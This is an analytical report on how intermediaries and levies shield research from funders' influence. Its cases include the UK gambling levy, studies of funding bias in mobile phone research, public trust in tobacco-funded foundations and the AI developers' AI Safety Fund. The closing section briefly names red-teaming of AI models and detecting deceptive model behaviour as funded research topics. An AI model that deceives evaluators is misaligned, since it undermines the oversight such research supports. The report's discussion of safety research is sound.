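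The other parts of the levy are working too. Seven organisations joined the prevention fund for England on 6 November 2026, bringing the total to 40, as Tupikova (2026) reported in *OHID Adds Gambling with Lives and Gamban to Levy Prevention Fund*. One of them, Gambling with Lives, is a charity set up by families bereaved by gambling-related suicide and has been among the industry's sharpest critics.

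#### The argument over industry partners

The first serious row was about companies taking part in the research. UKRI's call for partnerships appeared to allow businesses as partners, and critics feared that this would let gambling companies back into the research. One critic told Times Higher Education (*Gambling research 'at risk of going backwards' despite new levy*) that even after UKRI clarified the rules, organisations with gambling funding could still try to steer the research.

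UKRI replied that its definition of a business applied to every sector, not just gambling, and that it would allow such collaboration only where the research needed it. A study of how people chase their losses online, for example, may need betting records that only an operator has. But the operator could then influence which data the researchers see, as Facebook could with Social Science One. A levy prevents companies from withdrawing the money, but UKRI still needs a firewall to limit their influence through data and partnerships.

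### Objections to levies

#### Governments can steer or cut the money

A levy moves the power over renewal from companies to ministers, who have their own interests. The British government collects taxes from gambling, so it may not welcome a finding that would justify much tighter limits. It introduced the levy through secondary legislation, which is usually easier to change than an Act of Parliament. The Gambling Commission administers the levy under the government's strategic direction. The new research centre depends on the programme and might not survive its end in 2030, although UKRI could.

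The Gulf programme shows how governments can influence industry-funded research. The White House held up BP's money for months, and the states then secured half the seats on the board. The agreement sent grants primarily to institutions in the Gulf states, and by 2016 those institutions led all but one of the large research groups. There was a scientific case for this, since local researchers knew the Gulf best, but the arrangement also suited the governors. Governments can also pay less, as the EPA did when it roughly halved its core grants to the Health Effects Institute.

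Even so, ministers are probably less of a threat to the funding than companies. A company can quietly decide not to renew a donation, but a minister would have to change the regulations in public to abolish the levy, and opposition politicians, charities and journalists would ask why. Ministers could more easily influence which topics are studied. UKRI could guard against this by publishing any advice it receives from ministers, as the FDA did with its advice to CTIA.

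#### Research income rises and falls with gambling

Because the levy is a share of what the industry keeps from gamblers, researchers receive more when people lose more. British gambling yield reached a record £17.5 billion in 2025–26 (Tupikova, 2026, *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn*). The yield from online casinos grew by 14.8 per cent to £5.7 billion, while the yield from online betting shrank. At the levy rate of 1.1 per cent, online casinos would owe about £63 million, around half of what the whole levy raised in its first year. Researchers who persuaded the government to restrict online casinos would therefore reduce their own funding.

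The effect is small, though. In another invented example, suppose a study has a 1 in 20 chance of leading to a rule that cuts gambling by a tenth. The rule would reduce a £20 million levy-funded research budget by about £2 million a year, so the study's expected cost is £100,000 a year, spread across the whole field. If companies gave the same £20 million voluntarily, and an unwelcome study lowered the chance of renewal from 90% to 50%, the expected cost would be £8 million.

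It also makes some sense for the budget to grow with the problem, since a country where people lose more money gambling probably needs more research into gambling. But income could fall suddenly while long studies are under way. UKRI could keep some of the money from high-income years in reserve, or the government could fix the research budget for several years and adjust the levy rate to pay for it.

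## Whether the source of money changed the results of mobile phone studies

Firewalls and levies are meant to keep funders from influencing a study's results. Several teams have tried to measure that influence in mobile phone research by sorting published studies by funder and counting how many in each group reported an effect of the radiation. Studies funded only by the phone industry reported effects less often than the others. Reviewers have rarely recorded which studies used an intermediary, so it is much less clear whether using one changes this pattern.

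### Fifty-nine experiments on volunteers

*Source of Funding and Results of Studies of Health Effects* (Huss, Egger and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 59 laboratory experiments published between 1995 and 2005. Researchers in these experiments exposed volunteers to radio waves like those from a phone and measured brain activity, performance on mental tests, heart function, hormones or how the volunteers felt. Most of the experiments were small, with a median of 20 participants. The reviewers left out one study because its funder sold shielding against radio waves, and so had the opposite interest to phone companies. The University of Berne paid for the review from internal funds.

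Three reviewers sorted the studies into four groups by funding: industry alone, public agencies or charities, a mixture that included industry, and funding not reported. They checked whether each paper reported at least one statistically significant link (p below 0.05) between the exposure and anything related to health. Two colleagues who did not know who had written or paid for the papers repeated the check on the abstracts and titles and got identical results. But they did not assess the full text, which the main outcome was based on.

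| Funding | Studies with at least one significant effect | Studies whose authors concluded there was an effect | Odds ratio against public funding (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.78) |
| Public or charity | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 0.56 (0.08 to 3.80) |
| Not reported | 17 of 22 | 14 of 22 | 0.76 (0.12 to 4.70) |

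The odds ratios use the first column of counts. The odds for a group are the number of studies that found an effect divided by the number that did not. They are 4/8, or 0.5, for industry funding alone and 9/2, or 4.5, for public funding, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5/4.5, or 0.11. For mixed funding the odds are 10/4, or 2.5, which gives a ratio of 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. The ratio of 0.11 makes the difference look larger than the percentages do, since 33 per cent of industry-only studies found an effect, against 82 per cent of publicly funded ones.

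The intervals are wide because the counts are small. The usual method adds up one divided by each of the four counts (1/4 + 1/8 + 1/9 + 1/2 = 0.99), takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96. This gives the margin of error on a logarithmic scale, so the interval runs from the ratio divided by about 7 to the ratio multiplied by about 7. That range is 0.02 to 0.78, which is consistent with anything from a huge gap to a modest one but hard to reconcile with no gap. Half of the uncertainty comes from the 1/2, because only two publicly funded studies found nothing.

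The same calculation for mixed funding gives 0.08 to 3.80. Studies with mixed funding could therefore have had much lower or much higher odds of finding an effect than publicly funded ones. If one more of the eleven public studies had found no effect, the ratio would have been 0.94 instead of 0.56.

Comparing mixed funding with industry money alone is more useful for anyone designing an intermediary. The review does not report this comparison, but its counts imply that the odds of finding an effect were five times as high in mixed-funded studies as in studies funded only by industry, with an interval of 0.94 to 27. This suggests a real difference, but the interval just includes 1, which would mean no difference.

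### Other explanations for the gap

The industry-only studies also differed from the others in ways besides funding. They were older than the publicly funded studies (median publication year 1998 versus 2002) and used longer exposures (median three hours versus 20 minutes). Five of the 12 industry-only studies measured hormones, which none of the public or mixed-funded studies did. None tested mental performance, which 8 of the 14 mixed-funded studies did. When Huss and colleagues adjusted for features such as study design, quality and number of outcomes, the industry ratio stayed between 0.04 and 0.14, but they had too few studies to adjust for more than one feature at a time. When they used only the abstracts, the ratio was 0.29 and its interval (0.05 to 1.59) included 1, the value for no difference.

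A significant result can also arise by chance. If the radiation did nothing and each outcome independently had a 5 per cent chance of looking significant, about 59 per cent of studies with 17.5 outcomes, the median for industry-only studies, would still have found at least one "effect". With 10 outcomes, the median for public studies, about 40 per cent would have. Industry-only studies therefore reported effects less often than chance alone would produce, and public studies more often. Outcomes in one experiment usually overlap, so these figures are rough, but they are a reason to suspect both groups. Industry-funded researchers may have left out chance findings or corrected for them properly. Publicly funded researchers may have found something real, used faulty equipment or published mainly when they had something to report.

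A later review for the World Health Organization found no evidence that radio waves affect mental performance, according to *WHO systematic review finds no evidence that RF-EMF exposure impacts cognitive performance*, a summary by ARPANSA, the Australian radiation safety agency. Some of the earlier findings of an effect were therefore probably false positives. The industry-only studies can't be credited with getting this right, because none of them examined mental performance.

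Huss and colleagues suggested that public agencies and charities might also bias results, by favouring researchers with an environmentalist agenda whose studies could then exaggerate effects. They concluded that nobody knew which kind of funding gave the most accurate results.

### What mixed funding says about intermediaries

The most encouraging result for intermediaries concerns quality. Mixed-funded studies did best on all four safeguards that the reviewers checked.

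| Safeguard | Industry alone (12) | Public or charity (11) | Mixed (14) | Not reported (22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate randomisation | 10 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
| Participants and assessors both blinded | 1 | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Radiation dose properly measured | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Appropriate statistics | 3 | 3 | 7 | 1 |

Studies with mixed funding met 64 per cent of the criteria, compared with 39 per cent for publicly funded studies and 38 per cent for industry-only studies. Poor blinding usually makes false effects more likely, yet the industry-only studies had the worst blinding and reported the fewest effects. Better methods are therefore unlikely to explain their results.

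But "mixed" means only that industry and another funder both paid. The British programme run by an independent committee would count, and so would a project that a phone company designed while a university paid the salaries. The review did not record who chose the researchers or whether the companies saw results early. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because good laboratories attract several funders more easily.

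### The 2010 update and two studies with firewalls

van Nierop, Röösli and colleagues (2010), in *Source of funding in experimental studies of mobile phone use on health*, added 75 experiments published between 2005 and 2009, using only their abstracts. The counts for the later period below follow from the published group sizes, total and odds ratios.

| Funding | Effect in abstract, 1995–2005 | Effect in abstract, 2005–2009 | Odds ratio, 2005–2009 (95% interval) |
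|---|---|---|---|
| Industry alone | 4 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 0.33 (0.04 to 3.06) |
| Public | 7 of 11 | 9 of 33 | 1 |
| Mixed | 10 of 14 | 6 of 14 | 2.00 (0.54 to 7.39) |
| Not reported | 15 of 20 | 11 of 19 | 3.67 (1.12 to 12.05) |

Industry-only studies again reported the fewest effects, but this time the difference from publicly funded studies could easily have been chance. For both periods together, the ratio for industry-only studies was 0.55 (0.17 to 1.77), which fell to 0.20 (0.05 to 0.85) after adjustment for year of publication. The adjustment matters because the share of all studies reporting effects fell from 63 per cent in the earlier period to 36 per cent in the later one. More than half of the industry-only studies came from the earlier period, while three-quarters of the publicly funded ones came from the later period.

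One possible reason for the decline is better equipment. In some early experiments, volunteers may have known when the phone was on because they felt its warmth or heard it working. van Nierop and colleagues also suggested that some studies with no stated funder may have been small pilots whose authors emphasised effects to attract money for larger projects.

In two of the later papers, researchers who received phone industry money reported that their university had acted as a firewall between them and the companies. Both papers reported effects. Van Nierop and colleagues classed their funding as mixed, reasoning that the companies might have influenced the design when they agreed to pay, but probably not the data or the reporting.

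If the reviewers had counted the two papers as industry-funded, 3 of 11 industry studies would have reported an effect, the same proportion as the 9 of 33 public ones, and the odds ratio for 2005 to 2009 would have been 1 instead of 0.33. This fits the idea that a firewall removes the funding effect, but it also shows that the comparison depends heavily on how two papers are classified.

The two papers are also not really independent of each other, since all seven people who wrote one also worked on the other. According to EMF-Portal, the team for the earlier paper exposed 71 people to a phone signal for three hours and also gave them a sham session, and neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Wayne State University (2008), where one of the researchers worked, announced that the radiation appeared to cause or worsen insomnia, headaches and difficulty concentrating,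 which the phone companies are unlikely to have wanted. The joint British programme's experiments on police radio signals, however, found no effect on symptoms. Researchers with protected industry money have evidently been able to report either result, but a handful of papers is too few to show whether they did so as accurately as publicly funded researchers.

### The dispute over Interphone's money

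Researchers have made strong claims despite the lack of data. *Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors* (Choi, Moskowitz and colleagues, 2020) pooled studies that compared people with and without tumours. In the eight studies with some industry money, phone users had fewer tumours than other people (odds ratio 0.81, 0.74 to 0.89). In the 28 studies classed as having none, phone users had slightly more (1.07, 0.98 to 1.17).

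All eight studies belonged to Interphone, so they shared its firewall and its difficulty recruiting healthy people who didn't use mobile phones. That difficulty probably explains the low ratio. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the method. Interphone's Japanese team took no industry money, but one country is too few for a useful comparison.

de Vocht and Röösli (2021), in *Comment on Choi, Y.-J., et al. Cellular Phone Use*, defended Interphone's firewall. They wrote that experiments on people had shown such funding to improve quality without biasing results, and cited the two reviews by Huss, van Nierop and their colleagues. Röösli had worked on both reviews, but neither supports so strong a claim. The quality scores are for mixed funding, whether or not there was a firewall, and the evidence on firewalls is the two Swedish papers.

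de Vocht and Röösli were on firmer ground about a mistake in the classification. Research by the Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell, which found more tumours among phone users, had received money directly from the telecoms industry. In Myung, Moskowitz and colleagues (2021), *Reply to Comment on Choi, Y.-J., et al. Cellular Phone Use*, the critics of Interphone admitted that they had missed this, and pointed out that Hardell's conclusions did not suit the industry. That is fair, but it also means that direct industry money does not always buy a reassuring result.

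Choi and colleagues had also suggested that many Interphone researchers depended on industry for future grants and so might have "hidden conflicts". This is a form of the renewal threat, since a firewall around one study does not cover the next. Brzozek, Abramson and colleagues (2021), in *Comment on Choi et al. Cellular Phone Use and Risk of Tumors*, called the suggestion conjecture. Researchers could check it by listing each Interphone researcher's later grants and comparing those who received industry money with those who did not.

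### Genetic damage in cells and animals

Vijayalaxmi and Prihoda (2019), in *Funding Source, Quality of Publications and Outcome in Genetic Damage*, examined 225 papers containing 2,160 laboratory tests for genetic damage in mammalian cells. Among industry-funded studies, 80 per cent found no difference between exposed and unexposed cells and 10 per cent found more damage in exposed cells. Among government-funded studies, the figures were 49 and 23 per cent.

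The industry group was small. The paper's summary gives its size as 20 papers in one place and 29 in another, but only 20 matches the stated 9 per cent of the total. If 20 is correct, just two industry papers reported more damage. At the rate for government-funded papers, the expected number would be four or five, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in eight. The gap in "no difference" results is too large to attribute to chance so easily. Vijayalaxmi and Prihoda urged caution because the groups were so unequal in size.

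They also found that the industry-funded studies were better, using safeguards such as blinding and sham exposure more often. The industry's results may therefore have been closer to the truth. Their earlier paper on the same research, *Comprehensive Review of Quality of Publications and Meta-Analysis of Genetic Damage* (Vijayalaxmi and Prihoda, 2018), reported a bias towards papers that found damage, even in very small samples.

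The published response was mainly about research quality. Foster, Simkó and Verschaeve (2019), in *Confronting Risk of Bias in RF Bioeffects Research*, called the two papers "meritorious" and said they raised questions about how to improve research in the field. Vijayalaxmi and Foster (2021), in *Improving the Quality of Radiofrequency Bioeffects Research*, gave a harsher assessment, criticising the small samples, naive statistics and lack of hypotheses fixed in advance. They proposed more money for good studies and stricter review by journals.

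Vijayalaxmi and Foster have both had funders with an interest in the subject. Microwave News' *How Money and Power Dominate RF Research* (2023) reports that Vijayalaxmi's main sponsor was the US Air Force, which uses radar and has developed radio-wave weapons, and that Foster received research money from a phone industry group for many years. Foster called the support minor. These funding ties don't refute their criticisms of small samples and poor statistics, which anyone can check, but the Air Force's sponsorship shows that government-funded research isn't necessarily disinterested.

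*A scoping review and evidence map of radiofrequency field exposure and genotoxicity* (Weller, McCredden and colleagues, 2025) grouped the military and telecoms regulators with industry as funders with a possible vested interest. Such funders supported 173 of the 465 experiments, and about 29 per cent of those found significant genetic damage, compared with 74 per cent of the other 292. The gap was just as wide among higher-quality studies, at 25 per cent compared with 73 per cent.

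These figures give an odds ratio of about 0.15, close to the 0.11 for experiments on volunteers. But Weller and colleagues gave small and large studies equal weight, and some of them belong to a group that advocates stricter limits on exposure. Different funders also paid for different kinds of work. Of the 173 experiments with a possible vested interest, 142 used cells in dishes, and such experiments show damage less often than those on living animals. The gap remained among experiments on whole organisms, so this cannot be the full explanation. The choice of cells may itself be a form of funder influence, or it may reflect that experiments in dishes are cheaper and easier to control.

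Weller and colleagues did not treat firewalls as a separate category, and no other review seems to have done so since van Nierop and colleagues noticed the two Swedish papers.

Sorting studies by funder also misses industry pressure on scientists the industry does not fund. In the 1990s Henry Lai and N.P. Singh of the University of Washington reported DNA breaks in the brains of rats exposed to radio waves. According to Microwave News, George Carlo, who ran the American industry's research programme, wrote to the university's president all but demanding that Lai be fired. Arthur "Bill" Guy, the specialist Carlo relied on, asked the National Institutes of Health to end Lai's grant. Lai kept working, but a more cautious scientist might have changed subject, and any effect on that scientist's results would have been counted under public funding.

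### A test that would settle the matter

A better test would compare direct, buffered and public funding of the same question, such as whether three hours of phone radiation causes headaches. *Buffered* funding is company money that passes through an intermediary with a firewall. A panel with no stake in the answer would invite laboratories to apply, specify the exposure equipment, and assign qualified teams by lottery to a contract with a phone company, a grant from the intermediary, or a grant from a public research council. Every team would receive the same amount. Each funder would then treat its teams as it normally does, including in contract terms, comments on drafts and any hints about future grants.

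Before recruiting anyone, every team would register a protocol stating its main outcome, sample size and analysis, and the panel would publish all the results. This was not standard practice in the field's earlier years. Researchers at King's College London tested 120 people between September 2003 and June 2005 for *Are some people sensitive to mobile phone signals?* (2006). The registry entry for what appears to be the same study, ISRCTN's *The effect of mobile phone use on symptoms and neuroendocrine function* (2006), dates from January 2006 and lists no protocol or analysis plan. This is not improper, but readers cannot use the entry to check whether the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the data.

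A lottery would make the teams comparable, but it would also prevent the company from choosing the researchers, which is one of the main ways it can influence results. The test therefore needs a fourth group of teams that the company picks itself. The difference between this group's results and those of the teams randomly assigned to the company would measure the effect of that choice.

The panel would also need a way to know which teams were right, because a difference between funders' results would not show who was biased. In some comparisons, it could secretly make both sessions shams, so that any reported effect would be false. In experiments on cells, it could treat some coded samples with a chemical known to cause slight genetic damage. A funder would be encouraging false reassurance if its teams missed this damage, and false alarms if they found damage in untreated samples.

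The number of studies needed is a serious obstacle. Suppose the true rates were those in the review by Huss and colleagues, with mixed funding standing in for buffered funding. The panel would need about 26 studies in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap between direct and buffered funding (33 against 71 per cent). For the smaller gap between buffered and public funding (71 against 82 per cent), it would need about 260 in each, far more than all the experiments in the two reviews. It could use fewer studies by comparing the sizes of the measured effects instead of counting papers with at least one significant result.

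A cheaper first step would be to reclassify existing studies. Reviewers could ask each study's authors who picked the project, whether the funder saw results early and who approved publication, then compare studies of the same outcome from the same years. Authors may have forgotten or may give flattering answers, so reviewers should also ask for the contracts. This would be less convincing than a lottery, but it would distinguish studies with real firewalls from others in the broad category of mixed funding.

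Neither approach would measure influence over the choice of questions, because both compare studies of the same question. To measure that influence, the panel could ask a company, an intermediary and a public council each to draw up a research programme with the same budget. Experts who did not know who had written each programme could then judge how likely it was to detect a harm if one existed.

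## Whether outsiders trust research paid for through an intermediary

Even if a test like this showed that studies funded through an intermediary were as accurate as publicly funded ones, outsiders might not believe the next study, since few of them would know about the test and almost none could inspect the firewall. Research can look more or less captured by industry than it is. The Council for Tobacco Research looked respectable while lawyers picked some of its projects, and critics distrusted research paid for by British gambling donations even though, by some accounts, the regulator chose it. Surveys of trust therefore don't measure whether research is biased, but they do show what an intermediary has to overcome to be believed.

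### Studies with a food company among the partners

In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) asked American adults to judge a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful. The possible partners were the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a non-profit. Each participant read about one of the 15 possible combinations, from a single organisation to all four. The researchers recruited people through a website that pays for small online tasks, so the sample did not represent the country. They analysed only the responses of the 526 participants who could correctly name the partners afterwards.

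Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7 by agreeing or disagreeing with seven statements, including that the partners would work hard to avoid bias and that they would hide findings that did not suit them. Three more questions measured whether people would act on the results, for example by changing their diet. In a second experiment, 627 people answered questions about possible health benefits of genetically modified grain.

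Including Kellogg's lowered the fairness rating by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Adding the non-profit raised it by 0.41 and 0.27 points, and adding the university or the government agency made no clear difference. People who expected less fairness were also less willing to use the results.

| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grain |
|---|---|---|
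| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and the other three | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| The other three without Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

The other three partners together made up more than half of the gap between a study by Kellogg's alone and one without it. This estimate is rough because each of these groups had only 26 to 44 people.

In a third study, 222 people described the trans fat partnership in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77 per cent made a negative comment, against 28 per cent when it was not. About 30 per cent of those who read about Kellogg's thought the other partners might keep it in check, but a few expected the company to manipulate the government agency. One participant wrote that a food company's involvement "makes me think of the tobacco industry and all that corruption".

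### Whether announcing safeguards helps

Besley, Zahry and colleagues (2019) then tested three safeguards in *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence*. One was an arm's-length contract that gave the university's scientists sole control over design, interpretation and publication, much like a firewall. The others were an independent advisory board and a promise to release all the data and analyses. In the first experiment, 1,263 participants each read about one safeguard or none. In the second, 1,076 participants each read about up to three. The table gives fairness ratings for a partnership between Purdue and Kellogg's, except in the last row.

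| Safeguard | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 4.45 |
| Arm's-length contract | 4.78 | 4.88 |
| Advisory board | 4.68 | 4.61 |
| Open data | 4.68 | 5.17 |
| All three | Not tested | 5.01 |
| None, with the non-profit in place of Kellogg's | 5.70 | 5.81 |

The researchers concluded that safeguards had a limited effect, partly because they explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings of the company partnership in the second experiment. That figure understates the effect, since people's ratings varied a lot for other reasons. The contract closed about a third of the gap between the company and the non-profit in both experiments. Open data closed about a quarter of it in the first and half in the second. But the estimates are imprecise (the contract's effect in the second experiment could be from 0.02 to 0.84 points), and combining two or three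 safeguards did no better than using one.

These were also weak versions of the safeguards. Kellogg's both funded the study and helped conduct it, so no intermediary separated the company from the research. The advisory board had industry members and could only give guidance. Participants read a few sentences promising good conduct but were given no evidence that anyone had kept such a promise before.

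A newer experiment found a much larger effect from a company's right to review a paper before publication. Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and a representative sample of 1,500 American adults. Participants rated how much they believed a finding, then learned of a possible conflict of interest. In one case, a credit card company had supplied the data for a study of digital payments. Trust fell by 52 per cent, the largest drop in the survey, when the company had kept the right to review the paper, and rose by 12 per cent when it had waived that right.

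Economists accounted for almost all of that rise. The general public's trust rose by only 3 per cent, which could have been chance, but fell by 46 per cent when the company kept the right. A bad rule apparently lowers the public's trust much more than a good rule raises it. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers; for example, they counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20 per cent drop.

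Surveys about AI suggest a similar preference for outsiders. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72 per cent of Americans wanted independent experts to test the safety of AI systems, while 48 per cent wanted the government to do it and 37 per cent wanted each company to test its own. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans had a lower opinion of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general. Neither result shows whether people would still trust independent experts if AI companies paid them through an intermediary.

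### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World was formally independent but failed to win the trust of most of its field. Derek Yach, who had once run the World Health Organization's tobacco programme, announced it on 13 September 2017, according to *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*. The cigarette company Philip Morris International pledged it almost $1 billion over 12 years. The foundation said its rules gave it control of its research agenda and data, left it free to publish, and kept the company from influencing how it spent the money. These guarantees closely resembled the criteria that Cohen and colleagues had published in 2009, but Cohen and a colleague replied within months that the foundation did not meet the criteria.

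The World Health Organization refused to work with the foundation in 2017. In January 2018 the deans of 17 American and Canadian schools of public health announced that their schools would not collaborate with it either, according to *Heated tobacco products*. In early 2019 the foundation wrote an open letter to the WHO's executive board, proposing that they find a way to cooperate. *Public health round-up* reports that the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, refused again and advised governments to do the same. Some medical journals, including The BMJ, already had a policy of rejecting research funded by the tobacco industry.

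A better firewall would probably not have changed many of these decisions. Guidelines under the international tobacco treaty, quoted in *There is no place for Tobacco Industry sponsorship in Continuing Professional Development*, call on research bodies not to accept "direct or indirect tobacco industry funding", which by definition includes industry money passed through an intermediary. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* attributes the boycott entirely to the foundation's funding structure and its position as a proxy for the industry, rather than to the policies it recommended.

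The foundation's conduct gave critics further reasons to distrust the research it funded. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* covers its first four years and finds marked similarities to earlier corporate attempts to influence science. Its grants were also not always disclosed. In a 2020 article on smoking during the Covid-19 pandemic, a British doctor who also directed a health research company declared that the company had received no tobacco industry money. The journal's *Correction* (2021) added that the company had received grants from the foundation. The doctor may have believed the original statement, since someone who considers an intermediary independent may not count its grants as industry money. Readers who disagree need to know about the grants to take them into account.

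#### The case for the foundation

Some scientists argue that the tobacco industry should not be excluded from research, and that full disclosure is enough because readers can then judge the work for themselves. Legg, Bero and Lewandowsky, who reject this view, note in *The UK public's trust in tobacco industry involvement in science* (2024) that its supporters often have industry connections. Those connections are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they do not refute it. Smoking kills about 7 million people a year, and 80 per cent of smokers live in low- and middle-income countries, where tobacco policy has often advanced slowly. Research that helped even a small share of them quit could save many lives, whoever paid for it.

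However, the foundation also promoted switching to less harmful products while Philip Morris was introducing a new range of heated tobacco products in many countries. Research that favoured switching would help the company whether or not it was correct. Good studies of these products are still useful, but the foundation's choice of topic is weak evidence of its independence.

In late 2023 the foundation announced that it would change its name, and it is now called Global Action to End Smoking. It also ended its pledge agreement with Philip Morris after a final payment and said it would take no more tobacco money. This removes the threat of non-renewal, but people who object to where the money came from have no reason to change their minds while the organisation is still spending it.

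### Judging an intermediary by its payer's record

Barrios and colleagues use a simple model of how much a reader who cannot inspect a firewall should believe a study. In the model, *u* is the share of unwelcome results that bias turns into welcome ones. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that a product is safe. A study reports that it is safe, using a method that would find a safe product safe 80 per cent of the time and wrongly clear a harmful one 5 per cent of the time.

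| Share of unwelcome results that bias reverses (*u*) | Chance that the product is safe, after the report |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 80% | 54% |

The study should nearly settle the question if the funder is honest, but the reader learns almost nothing from it if the funder is completely dishonest. The funder's record is often the best available evidence about *u*. If a company has secretly steered research before, outsiders have reason to expect it to try again. A statement of independence shouldn't change their estimate much, because a company with a sham firewall would publish the same statement. People in the experiments who gave little credit to announced safeguards may therefore have been quite reasonable.

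By the same reasoning, findings that hurt the payer deserve extra weight, since bias would have worked against them. People seem to partly recognise this. When a paper relied on a ride-sharing company's private data, participants in the survey by Barrios and colleagues lowered their trust by 27 per cent if the result favoured the industry and by 13 per cent if it did not.

Besley and colleagues argue that refusing all industry-funded research would leave important and sound research undone. Refusing it all also gives a company with a bad record no reason to accept a strict firewall, because people will reject the research anyway. The British government and its research funding agency encourage industry partnerships, but *Conflicted and confused?* points out that this policy assumes companies and researchers have compatible interests, which is often untrue for firms whose products damage health.

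I think how much checking outsiders demand before they believe a study should depend on the payer's record. If the study has a protocol registered in advance and open data, readers can check it for bias and rely less on that record. They can't check the choice of questions this way, so the payer's record should matter more there, unless someone the payer did not choose has examined the intermediary's files. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites research from several industries in which outside audits made organisations' claims more credible than self-reporting alone.

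Refusing to partner with an intermediary is different from refusing to use its research. The World Health Organization could use a sound study from the foundation in a review of the evidence and still decline to become its partner. Using the study would carry little risk, but a partnership would have put the organisation's reputation behind the foundation, and indirectly behind Philip Morris.

### Credibility the payer has not earned

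Legg, Bero and Lewandowsky tested whether a separate foundation makes tobacco-funded science look better. They surveyed 1,580 British adults in October 2020 and analysed 1,337 responses. Each participant read a description of Philip Morris, the foundation or the charity Cancer Research UK, based on the organisation's own website. Participants then rated the organisation's scientists for competence and honesty, its research, and whether it would use science for the public's benefit. The average trust scores were 4.66 for Philip Morris, 5.04 for the foundation and 5.79 for the charity.

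The foundation's description left out its tobacco funding. When the researchers revealed this funding, participants' trust fell on every measure except competence. The declines were fairly small, about a quarter of the standard deviation of individual changes. More conservative participants lost less trust.

Legg, Bero and Lewandowsky conclude that sending money through a third party makes the science seem more trustworthy, and they want to prevent such arrangements. Their main comparison supports only the narrower claim that people who do not know who pays an intermediary trust it more than they trust the payer. It does not show how much of that extra trust would remain if everyone knew from the start who was paying. Money from a Bloomberg Philanthropies tobacco-control project paid for the survey, but the funder had no part in its design or analysis.

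The trans fat experiment suggests that a company can gain credibility from its research partners even when its role is public. A study by Kellogg's alone scored 3.64 for fairness, and a study by Kellogg's and the three other partners scored 4.56. Those partners scored 5.29 without Kellogg's, so including the company lowered their score by 0.73. A company that funds an intermediary with a good reputation could likewise gain credibility while the intermediary loses some, which gives the company a reason to fund it whatever the research finds.

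A company can also gain credibility from researchers it does not pay. The lead academics on Meta's election studies took no money from the company and had the final say over the text. But UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out that 12 of one paper's 30 authors were current or former Meta employees, and that every measurement relied on Meta's own systems.

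*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) finds that half of the social media research in top journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which went undisclosed. Readers who suspect undisclosed ties may also distrust researchers who have none. Only 2 per cent of the economists surveyed by Barrios and colleagues thought their profession disclosed conflicts properly. An intermediary can avoid adding to the problem by requiring grantees to name both the original payer and the intermediary in every paper.

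## AI safety research funds paid for by AI developers

AI developers also pay outsiders to study the dangers of their products. An independent administrator first ran their best-known fund, but within two years a trade body that the developers oversee took it over. The British government runs a larger programme that mixes public, charitable and company money. AI researchers often need the funder's models, computers and records as well as its money, which creates a difficulty for both programmes that hardly arose in research on cigarettes.

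### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a fund of more than $10 million for safety research. The McGovern and Packard foundations and the technologists Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn also contributed. The four companies had founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, earlier that year. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* gives one total for all eight contributors, so it does not show how much the companies gave.

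The companies paying for the fund chose its subject before its administrator started work. The fund would mainly support new ways to evaluate models and to *red-team* them, or deliberately try to make them misbehave. This partly fulfilled a promise the companies had made at the White House to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Such tests can embarrass a developer, but developers also need them and would otherwise have to design their own.

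The Meridian Institute, a non-profit consultancy that worked on subjects from climate to public health, administered the fund. Its advisory committee was to include independent scientists, people with grantmaking experience, and experts from AI companies. According to the Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023), Meridian would also draw on the expertise of the Forum's members. Company experts know things about the models that nobody else does, but a committee member from a company might also learn who had applied to study that company's models. The launch announcement did not explain whether company experts would see individual applications.

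#### The grants

The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). They worked on tests of biological risk, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour. One early grant paid the non-profit SecureBio to write 322 questions that test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The fund invited these recipients instead of holding an open competition, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Invitations save time, but they don't meet Cohen and colleagues' criterion that applicants compete, one of several they drew up for research funded by the tobacco industry.

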